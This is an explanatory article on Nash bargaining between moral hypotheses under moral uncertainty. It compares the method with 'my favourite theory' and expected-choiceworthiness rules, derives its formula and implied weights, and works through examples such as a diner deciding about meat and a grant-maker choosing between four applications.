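# Nash bargaining between hypotheses about values: combining competing utility functions under moral uncertainty

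## Uncertainty about values and the case for treating hypotheses as bargainers

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about what is right or worth valuing, as distinct from uncertainty about the facts. A person may know exactly how a farm treats its pigs and how much she would enjoy the pork, but still not know whether eating it is wrong. Catholic theologians debated a version of this problem from the sixteenth century onwards. Analytic philosophers took it up seriously only towards the end of the twentieth, and have since proposed several rules for choosing under moral uncertainty. Nash bargaining between hypotheses about values is one of the newer ones. It treats each moral view that the agent finds credible as a party to a negotiation, and uses a solution that the mathematician John Nash published in 1950 to work out what the parties would agree to. Much of its appeal comes from the defects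 of two older rules.

Eating meat is the stock example. In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) describe a diner who has 60% credence in a view on which eating meat is fine and 40% credence in a view on which it is morally on a par with cannibalism. She also likes vegetarian food, so even if eating meat is permissible, she prefers it only very slightly. They suggest that she might well do better to refrain, even though she thinks eating meat is more likely than not permissible. "Better" here means roughly what a conscientious person with her beliefs and options would choose, rather than what the true morality favors, since she does not know which morality is true.

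Some philosophers, including Elizabeth Harman, Brian Weatherson and Brian Hedden, argue that people should do what the true morality requires, whatever their moral credences. Anyone who proposes a rule for acting on moral credences, including bargaining, must assume that these philosophers are wrong and that there is a sense of "should" that depends on what the agent believes.

### Credence, choiceworthiness and utility

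A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, and an agent's credences in the rival moral theories sum to 1. Choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for choosing an option, according to a given theory. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) explains that some theories only rank options from best to worst, while others also specify how large one difference in choiceworthiness is compared with another. Nash bargaining needs theories of the second kind.

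The usual way to obtain the numbers is to look at how a theory ranks gambles. If a theory ranks A above B and B above C, we can set the value of A at 1 and C at 0, then find the lottery between A and C that the theory considers exactly as choiceworthy as B for certain. If that lottery gives A a 70% chance, the value of B is 0.7. The result is a von Neumann-Morgenstern (vNM) utility function, on which the value of any lottery is the probability-weighted average of the values of its outcomes. A theory has such a function whenever its ranking of lotteries satisfies a short list of consistency axioms. Some moral theories have no such function, including those that judge each gamble by its worst possible outcome, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt concede that they know of no way to fit these theories into their model.

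The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, however. If C were assigned 20 and A 50, B would get 41, and every comparison between lotteries would come out the same. Temperature scales also have an arbitrary zero and unit, which is why water freezes at 0 in Celsius and 32 in Fahrenheit. Only the ratios between differences survive a change of scale, so B is still seven tenths of the way from C to A. This arbitrariness is harmless as long as the agent consults one theory at a time.

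### Two standard rules and their difficulties

The diner's choice might look like this in numbers, on the temporary assumption that both columns use the same unit:

| | Meat is fine (60%) | Meat is gravely wrong (40%) |
|---|---|---|
| Eat meat | 1 | −100 |
| Refrain | 0 | 0 |

The simplest rule, called "my favourite theory", is to act on the theory with the highest credence. Here that is the permissive theory, at 60% against 40%, so the diner should eat the meat. The rule is easy to apply, and it never requires her to compare the 1 with the −100. But this also means that it ignores how much is at stake, so its advice would be the same if the −100 were minus a million.

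The rule's verdict also depends on how the agent counts theories. Suppose the diner notices that her permissive view is two views, one on which animals do not matter because they cannot reason, and one on which they do not matter because they cannot enter into agreements. She gives each 30%. The strict view, still at 40%, is now her favourite, so under the rule she must refrain, though she is as confident as before that eating meat is permissible. MacAskill and colleagues raise this objection using the same credences. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defend the rule, reply that two theories count as one if the agent is certain never to face a situation in which they give different prescriptions. But most moral outlooks come in many versions that differ only in rare cases, and these still count separately if the agent might face such a case. MacAskill and colleagues imagine an agent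 with 2% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in each of 98 versions of prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to the worse off. She would have to follow utilitarianism even when all 98 versions agree that she should do something else. Choosing the option most likely to be permissible, counting credence across all theories, avoids this problem but still ignores the stakes, so the diner would still eat the meat.

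The main alternative is to maximise expected choiceworthiness (MEC). The agent multiplies each theory's figure for an option by her credence in the theory, adds the results, and picks the option with the highest total:

- Eat meat: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−100) = −39.4
- Refrain: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0 = 0
- Refraining has the higher total, so she should refrain.

Under maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC), splitting the permissive view in two doesn't change the result, because the two credences of 0.3 still add up to 0.6. MEC also takes into account how much is at stake on each view. Most decision theorists would handle doubt about facts the same way, and this is the core of MacAskill and colleagues' case for MEC. In their example, a woman is certain that eating a chicken would be wrong if chickens are persons, but she is unsure whether they are. She can't tell whether her doubt is about what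 chickens can experience, which is a factual matter, or about what it takes to be a person in the morally relevant sense. If the two kinds of doubt called for different rules, she would have reason to spend a good deal of effort finding out which kind she has before deciding what to eat, which seems absurd.

But this calculation assumed that the two theories share a common unit. The unit of a vNM function is arbitrary, so we can replace −100 with −0.1 in the strict theory without changing how it ranks options or lotteries. The total for eating meat then becomes 0.6 − 0.04 = 0.56, and MEC favours eating meat. MEC therefore gives no verdict until something fixes the exchange rate between the theories' units. A claim that a difference in value on one theory is larger or smaller than a difference on another is called an intertheoretic comparison. Philosophers disagree about whether such claims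 are ever true and, if they are, how anyone could know them.

Even a natural-looking exchange rate between theories can have implausible results. Hedden compares total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the sum of happiness, with average utilitarianism, which ranks them by the mean, and equates one unit of total happiness with one unit of average happiness. Suppose a policy would raise the population from 6 billion to 24 billion and halve average happiness. Under MEC, the agent must support it unless she is more than 99.9999999916% confident in the average view. MacAskill and colleagues reply that some comparisons are obvious. A utilitarian theory that counts only humans and one that counts every sentient creature agree about the value of a human life, so that value can serve as the common unit. This reply works for closely related theories but helps much less when someone is torn between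 utilitarianism and an absolute ban on eating pork. For such cases, they fall back on normalisation, which puts theories on one scale by a formal rule.

Even with a common unit, MEC can lead to fanaticism, where a hypothesis with very low credence determines the choice because its stakes are enormous. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give the example of Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects are not sentient. About 10<sup>19</sup> insects are alive at any time, more than a billion for every human being. If an insect's suffering mattered as much as a person's, a credence of one in a million that insects suffer would still give them over a thousand times the expected weight of humanity. Heiyau therefore devotes nearly all her time, money and energy to relieving insect suffering, though she is almost certain that this is worthless. Her doubt is at least partly factual, but purely moral doubt can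 have the same effect. Someone might never take a holiday again because of a slight credence that holidays are as bad as walking past a drowning child.

The arithmetic breaks down when the stakes are infinite. In a case from MacAskill and colleagues, Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie. He is 99% confident in utilitarianism and has 1% credence in an absolutist view that never permits lying. If that view makes lying infinitely bad, the lie's expected choiceworthiness is minus infinity, as it would be at any credence above zero. If Doug also has some credence in a view on which letting the ten die is infinitely wrong, the expected choiceworthiness of not lying is minus infinity too, and MEC can no longer rank the two options. MacAskill and colleagues mainly reply that the possibility of an infinitely good heaven causes the same trouble for ordinary decisions about facts, so whatever solves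 the problem there should solve it here. That reply is fair, though they also grant that no wholly satisfactory solution exists.

It is debatable how heavily fanaticism counts against MEC. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt are not sure that fanaticism is a fault, or that a reasonable rule can avoid it. After all, the multiplication that leads Heiyau to her insects also gave the attractive answer about dinner.

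### From a parliament to a bargain

An agent facing moral uncertainty also resembles a group whose members disagree, because the moral theories it finds plausible favor different actions but it can only act as a whole. Groups have well-studied ways of reaching a decision without first agreeing on a common measure of everyone's interests, and some of these methods may also work for moral uncertainty. The analogy is limited, though, because group members have interests of their own, while nobody is wronged if a moral theory gets nothing. The case for using these methods therefore has to rest on whether they give good advice, not on fairness to the theories.

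The idea first took the form of a parliament. In *Moral uncertainty*, a blog post about work with his fellow philosopher Toby Ord, Bostrom (2009) imagined that each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain for one another's support and then vote, and the agent does what the parliament decides. Under a plain majority vote, a theory with 51% of the seats would always win, so its delegates would have no reason to compromise. Bostrom therefore had the delegates believe that each option's chance of adoption equals its share of the vote, which gives even a large majority a reason to make deals. In reality the option with the most votes always wins, so the agent never has to choose at random. Bostrom thought that someone with 90% credence in egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism would live mostly selfishly but perhaps give some of her income to research on existential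 risks, because the utilitarian delegates would give up influence on other issues to get it.

Bostrom described all this as an under-determined metaphor. Newberry and Ord's *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2021) traces the idea to a suggestion he made in 2006, develops it more fully and applies it to an example. Kira can order pork pie, linguine with clams or lentil curry. She has 40% credence that only human welfare counts, 30% that the welfare of pigs and many other animals also counts but that of clams is negligible, 10% that the welfare of all animals counts, and 20% in a flat prohibition on pork. The theory she finds most likely favours the pie. The linguine is the option most likely to be permissible, at 50%. Newberry and Ord expect the parliament to settle on the curry, because few delegates would rank it first but none would strongly object to it.

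They can only expect that verdict, because they reach it by judging how the delegates would probably negotiate, and the model provides no way to calculate it. They also admit that voting can produce paradoxes. With credence split evenly among three theories, a parliament can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each by two thirds of the votes. They add that fully specifying the parliament might be about as hard as finding the ideal form of government.

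Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use bargaining without voting. Most voting methods use only the order in which each voter ranks the options, whereas bargaining theory also uses the size of the differences, which von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities supply. Their rule selects the option with the largest product of the hypotheses' gains, each raised to the power of the agent's credence in that hypothesis. It does not require a common scale for the theories' utilities. The 2019 draft and the working paper *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Cotton-Barratt and Greaves 2023) tentatively ranked bargaining below at least one version of maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC). The journal article of the same title (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt 2024) treated the comparison as an open question. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant 2025) developed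 a different bargaining approach, based on the intuition that an agent should divide resources in proportion to her credences.

A bargain here is a situation in which several agreements would each leave every party better off than no agreement, but the parties rank those agreements differently. An example adapted from MacAskill and colleagues illustrates the remaining terms. Rebecca has equal credence in two hypotheses about a good life, one that only pleasure matters and the other that only self-realisation does. She can choose a decadent life, a secluded life of study, or a middle path that has almost all the pleasure of the first and almost all the self-realisation of the second. On a scale from 0 to 1 for each hypothesis, with pleasure listed first, the decadent life is worth (1, 0), the life of study (0, 1) and the middle path (0.95, 0.95).

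The feasible set contains every pair of utilities that Rebecca can bring about, with lotteries allowed. Tossing a coin between decadence and study gives (0.5, 0.5), which is feasible but worse than the middle path on both hypotheses. The Pareto frontier consists of the feasible points from which no hypothesis can gain without another losing. For Rebecca, these are the three lives, the lotteries between decadence and the middle path, and the lotteries between the middle path and study.

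The disagreement point gives the utilities that the hypotheses would receive if they reached no agreement, and gains are measured from it. When people bargain, it is usually a matter of fact, such as the house going unsold or the strike continuing. It strongly affects the outcome, because a party who loses little by walking away can hold out for better terms. If disagreement would leave Rebecca's pleasure hypothesis at 0.9 instead of 0, no acceptable agreement could put it below 0.9, which would rule out nearly all the lotteries that lean towards study. But Rebecca's hypotheses do not actually negotiate, so there is no fact about what would happen if negotiations failed. Whoever uses the model has to choose the disagreement point, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt propose judging each candidate by whether it yields sensible advice.

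## Setting up the bargain and computing its solution

Once the agent has chosen a disagreement point, she supplies her credences, a utility function for each hypothesis and a list of options. The method then computes a solution, which is either one option or one lottery over options. Most of the steps in Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's model already appear in Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950).

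### The inputs

The agent first lists the hypotheses in which she has some credence, with p<sub>i</sub> as her credence in hypothesis i. For each hypothesis, she then assigns a vNM utility u<sub>i</sub> to every option. If an option's result is uncertain, she uses its expected utility, calculated with her own probabilities about the facts. Lloyd points out in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* that the model therefore uses the agent's beliefs about what each option would bring about for every hypothesis. The hypotheses differ only in the value they assign to the results.

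The agent therefore puts doubt about facts into the utilities and doubt about values into the credences. Under MEC with a common unit, the totals are the same wherever the agent puts a doubt, but in a Nash bargain they generally differ. The woman in MacAskill and colleagues' example cannot tell whether her doubt about chickens is factual or moral, but she would have to classify it before she could set up the bargain.

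The agent next lists the options and every lottery over them. If a lottery gives option a with probability q<sub>a</sub>, its utility on hypothesis i is the sum of q<sub>a</sub> × u<sub>i</sub>(a) over all the options. With two hypotheses, the agent can plot each option as a point on a graph, and the lotteries between two options fill in the straight line between their points. Including the lotteries therefore makes the feasible set convex, meaning that it contains the whole line between any two of its points. The lotteries matter for the mathematics and also for the advice, since the solution may itself be a lottery. Nash accepted that a fair bargain between two people might be an agreement to let chance decide which of them benefits.

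The last input is the disagreement point d, which has one number d<sub>i</sub> for each hypothesis, on the same scale as that hypothesis's utilities. Unless otherwise stated, the examples use the anti-utopia point because it is the simplest choice for showing how the calculation works.

### The product of gains

The agent now discards every feasible point that is worse than d on any hypothesis. Among the points that remain, she looks for the one with the largest value of

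(u<sub>1</sub> − d<sub>1</sub>)<sup>p<sub>1</sub></sup> × (u<sub>2</sub> − d<sub>2</sub>)<sup>p<sub>2</sub></sup> × … × (u<sub>n</sub> − d<sub>n</sub>)<sup>p<sub>n</sub></sup>

Nash's formula had no exponents, because he assumed the two bargainers were equally skilled. Anbarci and Sun credit the weighted version to John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who proposed it in 1972. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use the agent's credences as the weights, because a hypothesis should count for more if the agent finds it more likely.

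One of Nash's examples helps explain why the gains are multiplied. Bill and Jack can swap belongings but have no money. In the solution, Bill gives Jack his book, whip, ball and bat in return for Jack's pen, toy and knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, so the product is 60. The ball is worth 2 to Bill and only 1 to Jack. If Bill kept it, the gains would be 14 and 4, which have a larger sum but a product of only 56. Giving up the ball reduces Bill's gain by a seventh and raises Jack's by a quarter. The product depends on these proportional changes, and in the weighted version the credences determine how much each one counts.

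Proportional changes do not depend on units. If someone doubled all of Jack's utilities, the ball would raise his gain from 8 to 10, which is still an increase of a quarter. In the general formula, multiplying one hypothesis's utilities by a positive number k multiplies every product by the same amount, k<sup>p<sub>i</sub></sup>, so the ranking of the options does not change. Adding a constant to the utilities does not change the ranking either, because the same constant is added to d<sub>i</sub> and cancels out. The agent can therefore choose any zero and unit for each hypothesis, and she does not need an exchange rate between hypotheses.

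The exponents also prevent the double-counting found in "my favourite theory". If the agent replaces one hypothesis at 60% with two identical copies at 30% each, the product contains x<sup>0.3</sup> × x<sup>0.3</sup>, which equals the original x<sup>0.6</sup>. Without the exponents, splitting a hypothesis would increase its influence. *Geometric UDT*, an essay on machines that have to learn what people value, starts from the unweighted product and then suggests weights for a similar reason. Kaczmarek and colleagues omit the exponents, and in their version credences affect the result through the disagreement point.

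The discarding step is easy to forget because the formula doesn't show it. Suppose Rebecca, who has equal credence in pleasure and self-realisation, takes the coin toss between decadence and study as her disagreement point, so that d = (0.5, 0.5). The middle path, at (0.95, 0.95), has gains of 0.45 on both hypotheses and an unweighted product of 0.2025. Now add a life of drudgery, which is worth (0, 0). Its gains are both −0.5, so their product is 0.25. A program that only maximised the product would therefore choose drudgery, the worst life available on either hypothesis. A reader's comment on *Geometric UDT* raises the same problem.

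With three hypotheses, an option that is worse than d on two of them and better on the third also has a positive product. With fractional exponents, a negative number raised to a power such as 0.6 has no real value, so a program may report an error or return a complex number. Imposing the condition u<sub>i</sub> ≥ d<sub>i</sub> before multiplying prevents both problems. *Bargaining*, a set of university lecture notes, includes this condition in the problem statement, as does Greaves in *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, a talk on an early version of the approach.

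Nash considered only cases in which both bargainers could gain. If some hypothesis cannot gain at any of the remaining points, the product is zero at all of them and the formula cannot distinguish between those points. Greaves notes that this happens whenever the agent has any credence in a theory that values all outcomes equally. *Geometric UDT* describes another case, in which one hypothesis is the exact negative of another. If d is feasible, any gain on one of the pair is a loss on the other, so the only points that survive the discarding step leave both exactly at d. The product is then zero even at points that are much better on a third hypothesis.

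A fairly simple repair is to drop from the product any hypothesis whose gain is zero at every point left after discarding, and then maximise the product for the others. This doesn't affect the dropped hypotheses, which assign the same value to all the remaining points. But if the list includes the exact opposite of every hypothesis on it, and the disagreement point d is feasible, no hypothesis can gain and the agent is left at d.

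### The logarithmic form

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and a larger number always has a larger logarithm. The agent can therefore maximise this sum instead and arrive at the same answer:

p<sub>1</sub> log(u<sub>1</sub> − d<sub>1</sub>) + p<sub>2</sub> log(u<sub>2</sub> − d<sub>2</sub>) + … + p<sub>n</sub> log(u<sub>n</sub> − d<sub>n</sub>)

This version is much easier to compute. The unknowns are the lottery's probabilities, one per option, and each u<sub>i</sub> is an average of known utilities weighted by those probabilities. The logarithm of such an average is concave, meaning that its graph never bends upwards, and a sum of concave functions with positive weights is also concave. A concave function has no minor peaks, so a search can't get stuck on one. A program can start from any lottery with positive gains on every hypothesis, keep making small changes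 that increase the sum, and stop when no small change does. Standard software does this quickly even with thousands of options.

Concavity also guarantees that the best point is unique. If two different points tied for the highest sum, the point halfway between them would be feasible, because the feasible set is convex, and it would score higher than either. Several lotteries may still produce the best point, and the method treats them as equally good. Because the logarithm falls without limit as a gain approaches zero, the solution gives every hypothesis some gain, however low its credence, whenever there is a feasible point at which they all gain.

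The order of operations matters. The agent first averages over the facts to get each u<sub>i</sub>, then subtracts d<sub>i</sub> and takes the logarithm, and finally averages over the hypotheses. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give an example with two equally likely states of the world, two equally credible theories and a disagreement point of (0, 0). Act a has utilities (2, 1) in one state and (1, 2) in the other. Act b has utilities (2, 1) in both. Averaging over the states gives (1.5, 1.5) for a and (2, 1) for b, so the weighted products are 1.5 and about 1.41, and the agent chooses a. MEC, which averages everything without taking logarithms, ranks the two acts equally if the theories share a unit. Taking logarithms of the individual outcomes before averaging over the states would also produce a tie, but mistakenly.

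The method is in effect averse to risk across hypotheses but neutral about risk within each one, so the agent has to separate factual from moral uncertainty when she sets up the problem.

### The implied weights

At the solution, no small move to another feasible point can raise the sum of logarithms. If u<sub>i</sub> rises by a tiny amount, the sum rises by that amount times

w<sub>i</sub> = p<sub>i</sub> / (u<sub>i</sub> − d<sub>i</sub>)

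This is the slope of p<sub>i</sub> log(u<sub>i</sub> − d<sub>i</sub>). Let u* be the solution and v any other feasible point. The points between them are all feasible, again because of convexity. A short move from u* towards v changes the sum in proportion to the total of w<sub>i</sub> × (v<sub>i</sub> − u*<sub>i</sub>) over the hypotheses, with each w<sub>i</sub> calculated at u*. If this total were positive, the move would increase the sum and u* would not be the solution. So the total is zero or negative for every v, which means that u* maximises the weighted sum w<sub>1</sub>u<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>u<sub>2</sub> + … + w<sub>n</sub>u<sub>n</sub> among feasible points.

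The Nash solution therefore maximises a weighted sum of utilities, much as MEC does. It is what MEC would recommend if the agent chose units so that every hypothesis's gain at the solution counted as 1. But she can't use this to skip the bargain, because she only learns the weights by solving it. Adding an option or moving the disagreement point can also change the weights, even if her credences and the hypotheses stay the same. *Geometric UDT* describes the result as maximising expected utility with a "fair prior" in place of the agent's honest one.

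The weights also give a quick way to check a proposed answer by hand. At the solution, w<sub>i</sub> times the gain on hypothesis i is simply p<sub>i</sub>, and the p<sub>i</sub> sum to 1. A point with positive gains on every hypothesis is therefore the solution exactly when every option v satisfies

p<sub>1</sub> × (gain at v ÷ gain at the solution) + … + p<sub>n</sub> × (gain at v ÷ gain at the solution) ≤ 1

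where each term uses the gains on its own hypothesis. It is enough to check the pure options, because the left-hand side for a lottery is an average of the left-hand sides for the options in it.

### Two opposed options

The simplest bargain has two hypotheses and two options, a and b, where the first hypothesis favours a and the second favours b. Since the agent may choose each scale freely, let a be worth 1 and b worth 0 on the first hypothesis, and the reverse on the second. The anti-utopia point is then (0, 0). A lottery that gives a with probability λ is worth (λ, 1 − λ). If p is the credence in the first hypothesis, the agent has to maximise

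p log λ + (1 − p) log(1 − λ)

The slope of this expression is p/λ − (1 − p)/(1 − λ), which is positive when λ is below p, zero when λ equals p, and negative when λ is above p. The best lottery therefore gives a with probability p and b with probability 1 − p. This is the random dictator point, the lottery produced by drawing a hypothesis at random according to the credences and choosing the option that is best under that hypothesis.

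For another disagreement point, the same calculation gives λ = d<sub>1</sub> + p(1 − d<sub>1</sub> − d<sub>2</sub>), provided that both hypotheses can gain. The first hypothesis gets its disagreement utility plus a share p of the surplus. For example, with p = 0.6 and d = (0.5, 0), the lottery gives a with probability 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.8 instead of 0.6. If the formula gives a value above 1 or below 0, the solution is the nearer pure option.

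The diner can only eat the meat or refrain. With d at the anti-utopia point, the theorem implies that she should eat it with probability 60%, which is her credence that eating meat is fine. The −100 in her table has no effect because rescaling both hypotheses to run from 0 to 1 removes it. Greaves gets the same kind of result with credences of 90% and 10%, using the random dictator point for d. So in the standard example, the method fails to give the verdict that made sensitivity to stakes look attractive.

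Greaves and Cotton-Barratt explain that without a common unit, "high stakes" can only mean that a choice matters much more than other choices by a theory's own standards. With only two options, there is nothing to compare the choice with, but a third option can provide a comparison.

### Adding a compromise

Suppose three options are worth (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1), and the disagreement point d is again (0, 0). Greaves and Cotton-Barratt report that the bargain selects the middle option over either extreme and any lottery when the credence in the first hypothesis is between 0.3 and 0.7.

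We can confirm this by hand using the check that follows from the implied weights. The compromise has a gain of 0.7 under each hypothesis. Comparing it with the first extreme gives the condition p × 1/0.7 ≤ 1, so p can be at most 0.7. Comparing it with the other extreme gives (1 − p) × 1/0.7 ≤ 1, so p must be at least 0.3.

When p is above 0.7, the agent should mix the compromise with the first extreme. The compromise then has probability (1 − p)/0.3, which falls from 1 at p = 0.7 to 1/3 at p = 0.9. If the two hypotheses shared a unit, MEC would choose the compromise over the same range of credences, but it would switch completely to the first extreme as soon as p passed 0.7, instead of shifting gradually as the bargain does.

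The better the compromise, the wider the range of credences over which it wins. An option worth (c, c), with c above one half, wins for credences from 1 − c to c. Rebecca's middle path is worth (0.95, 0.95), so with d at (0, 0) she should choose it unless she is more than 95% confident in one of her hypotheses.

### Four grant applications

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe a grant-maker, Abdullah, who has to choose between four applications. He divides his credence between a utilitarianism that counts all sentient creatures and one that counts only humans. The utilities come from their example, and the gains are measured from the disagreement point d = (10, 0).

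| Application | All species | Humans only | Gains over d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers to poor communities | 10 | 10 | (0, 10) |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 | (10, 0) |
| Local eradication of a disease | 15 | 9 | (5, 9) |
| Migraine research on rats | −50 | 0 | (−60, 0) |

The disease mostly affects humans but also harms some animals, so eradicating it does fairly well on both theories. The migraine researchers propose to inject rats with an enormous number of random chemicals. Cash transfers are better than this on both theories, so the research is not on the Pareto frontier, but the other three applications are. The lowest all-species utility on the frontier is 10, for cash transfers, and the lowest humans-only utility is 0, for leaflets. This gives d = (10, 0), the anti-utopia point of the frontier.

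The discarding step removes the migraine research because its all-species utility is far below 10. Cash transfers and leaflets remain, but each has a gain of zero on one theory, so its product is zero. Eradication is the only pure option with a positive product, so it is the natural candidate to test.

Let p be Abdullah's credence in the all-species theory. Comparing eradication with cash transfers gives (1 − p) × 10/9 ≤ 1, which holds if p is at least 0.1. Comparing eradication with leaflets gives p × 10/5 ≤ 1, which holds if p is at most 0.5. The inequality for migraine research holds at any credence, because its left-hand side is negative. Abdullah should therefore fund eradication at any credence from 0.1 to 0.5.

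When the credence p is above 0.5, the solution is a lottery between leaflets and eradication. If t is the probability of leaflets, the gains are 5 + 5t and 9 − 9t. The slope of the sum of logarithms is zero when p/(1 + t) = (1 − p)/(1 − t), which simplifies to t = 2p − 1. At a credence of 0.7, the lottery gives leaflets a 40% chance and eradication a 60% chance. The table shows how the product changes around that point.

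| Probability of leaflets | Gains | Weighted product at p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | (5, 9) | 5.96 |
| 20% | (6, 7.2) | 6.34 |
| 40% | (7, 5.4) | 6.48 |
| 60% | (8, 3.6) | 6.30 |
| 80% | (9, 1.8) | 5.55 |
| 100% | (10, 0) | 0 |

The product changes little near its maximum, so small errors in Abdullah's credences would lower it only slightly. If his credence p is below 0.1, he should mix eradication with cash transfers, choosing cash transfers with probability 1 − 10p.

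The implied weights at p = 0.7 are 0.7/7 = 0.1 for the all-species theory and 0.3/5.4, or about 0.056, for the humans-only theory. With these weights, leaflets and eradication both score 2, and cash transfers score about 1.56. Leaflets and eradication have to tie because a lottery can only maximise a weighted sum if all the options in it score equally well. Every lottery between them has the same weighted sum, so Abdullah can't derive the 40% probability from the weights alone and has to maximise the product.

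The example also shows how the bargaining solution is independent of units. If Abdullah multiplied the whole humans-only column by ten, every product would rise by the same factor, about 2, and the solution would still be 40% leaflets and 60% eradication. Under MEC, if he treated the original numbers as sharing a unit, leaflets would beat eradication at p = 0.7 by 14 to 13.2. After the multiplication, eradication would win with 37.5, against 37 for cash transfers and 14 for leaflets.

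### Hypotheses that do not fit

The method needs a vNM utility function for every hypothesis, and some moral theories don't have one. The clearest cases are theories that only rank options from best to worst. In the three-option example, such a theory would rank the first extreme best and the compromise second, but any number between 0 and 1 would represent the compromise equally well. The result depends on that number, because the compromise wins up to a credence of 0.7 if it is worth 0.7 on the first hypothesis, but only up to 0.49 if it is worth 0.49. Kaczmarek and colleagues also exclude purely ordinal theories, and point to voting methods as an alternative.

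The same numbers give an odd result even for theories that do fit. Suppose the first hypothesis counts only lives, and the three options save 100, 49 and 0 people. If it is neutral about risk, the compromise has a utility of 0.49. If it is averse to risk, with utility equal to the square root of the fraction saved, the compromise has a utility of 0.7. Both are valid vNM functions. At a credence of 0.6, the risk-averse version leads to the compromise for certain, while the neutral version leads to a lottery with a 22% chance of the first extreme. Yet the two versions might agree completely about how much better it is to save 100 people than 49. Lloyd stresses that a vNM function need not measure differences in moral value, and he sees no reason why a theory's attitude to risk should affect how much of a donor's money goes to its favoured cause. This complaint seems fair, at least when the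 agent faces no uncertainty about the facts.

Theories that treat risk differently are even harder to include. Take two opposed options, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and suppose that under the first hypothesis, a lottery is worth only as much as its worst possible outcome. A lottery between the two options is then worth 0 under that hypothesis, however unlikely the bad outcome is. The lotteries no longer fill in the line between the options, so the feasible set is not convex. With d at (0, 0), every option and every lottery has a product of zero, so the random dictator result no longer holds.

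Less extreme theories have the same problem. Lloyd mentions risk-avoidant theories, which give extra weight to the worst outcomes without ignoring the rest. He also cites Sergio Tenenbaum's view that deontological rules apply to intentional acts, and that adding risk turns an act into a different act instead of making the same one less probable. Theories with cyclic rankings do not fit either, and neither does an absolutist who would save ten lives if possible but would not accept any chance, however small, of telling a lie to do so. Nash's assumptions require some lottery between the best and worst outcomes to be exactly as good as the intermediate outcome, and no such lottery exists for this absolutist.

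Greaves and Cotton-Barratt reply that MEC has the same limitation, and call it "a little awkward". Lloyd takes it more seriously, because any positive credence in one of these theories makes the method inapplicable. He proposes replacing the Nash solution with a rule called Position Maximin, which doesn't need vNM utilities. An agent who wants to keep the Nash solution could leave these theories out and scale up her other credences until they sum to 1, but she would then be acting as if she were certain the omitted theories were false.

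## Choosing a bargaining solution: the axioms and what they mean for hypotheses

A bargaining solution is a rule that takes a feasible set and a disagreement point and returns one feasible point. One such rule maximises the product of the gains, but an agent could instead maximise the smallest gain, or give every hypothesis the same fraction of the most it could gain. Nash defended the product rule by listing properties that a reasonable solution should have and proving that no other rule has all of them. He was writing about bargaining between two people, so an agent who applies the rule to moral theories has to check whether each property still makes sense.

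### Nash's four axioms

For two parties, the axioms are as follows.

- Scale invariance: changing the zero or the unit of one party's utilities does not change which option or lottery the rule selects.
- Pareto optimality: the rule never selects a point if some other feasible point is better for both parties.
- Symmetry: if the bargain looks exactly the same after the parties swap places, the rule gives them equal gains.
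- Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA): if the rule selects a point from a large set, it selects the same point from any smaller set that still contains it. The disagreement point stays where it was.

Nash did not list the first axiom separately, because he had already defined utilities only up to a choice of scale.

### Why only the product satisfies them

Abdullah's grant applications illustrate the proof. Suppose he has equal credence in the all-species and humans-only theories, so symmetry can apply. With d at (10, 0), the gains are (0, 10) for cash transfers, (10, 0) for leaflets and (5, 9) for eradicating the disease. Eradication has the largest product of gains, 45, and no lottery has a larger one. By the proof, any rule that satisfies the four axioms must select eradication.

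1. Divide all the gains on the first theory by 5 and all the gains on the second by 9. Eradication moves to (1, 1), cash transfers to (0, 1.11) and leaflets to (2, 0). By scale invariance, this cannot affect the answer.
2. Add up the two coordinates of each point. The totals are 2, 1.11 and 2, and in general no feasible point can total more than 2. Near (1, 1), a small move changes the product by about as much as it changes the sum, so a short step towards a point with a larger total would give a product above 1, and (1, 1) would not have had the largest product. All the points that leave neither theory below d therefore lie inside the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2).
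3. Pretend that the whole triangle is feasible. It looks the same when the theories swap places, so symmetry requires equal gains, and Pareto optimality requires a point on the outer edge. Only (1, 1) meets both conditions.
4. Shrink the triangle back to the real feasible set. That set still contains (1, 1), so by IIA the rule must select it there too. Undoing the rescaling turns (1, 1) back into eradication.

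Nash drew a large square instead of a triangle so that it would also enclose points worse than d, such as the migraine research on rats.

Symmetry and Pareto optimality determine the solution only for the imaginary case in step 3. The triangle in that case includes grants nobody has applied for, such as one worth 18 on the humans-only theory. IIA then implies that the solution stays the same when the options are limited to the real ones. Most of the argument therefore depends on IIA, and economists who reject the product rule usually reject this axiom.

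### Pareto optimality and scale invariance for hypotheses

Pareto optimality is at least as plausible for hypotheses as for people. Two people who distrust each other may miss a deal that would benefit both. But if every hypothesis that Abdullah finds credible ranks cash transfers above the migraine research, he can be sure that cash transfers are the better choice without knowing which hypothesis is right. This holds only if his list is complete, so an agent who has left out theories without vNM utilities can't be quite as sure.

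Scale invariance also carries over, since a rule's advice shouldn't depend on an arbitrary choice of unit. Under this axiom, the agent doesn't need intertheoretic comparisons, but she also can't use any that she has. MacAskill and colleagues would compare Abdullah's two theories using a common unit, the value of a human life, but the bargain doesn't use that unit. Ignoring such comparisons matters most when the stakes are far larger on one hypothesis than on the other.

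### From symmetry to credences

Nash justified the symmetry axiom by assuming that the bargainers are equally skilled, but hypotheses have no bargaining skill. The agent also usually finds some hypotheses more likely than others, so the axiom can apply only when her credences are equal.

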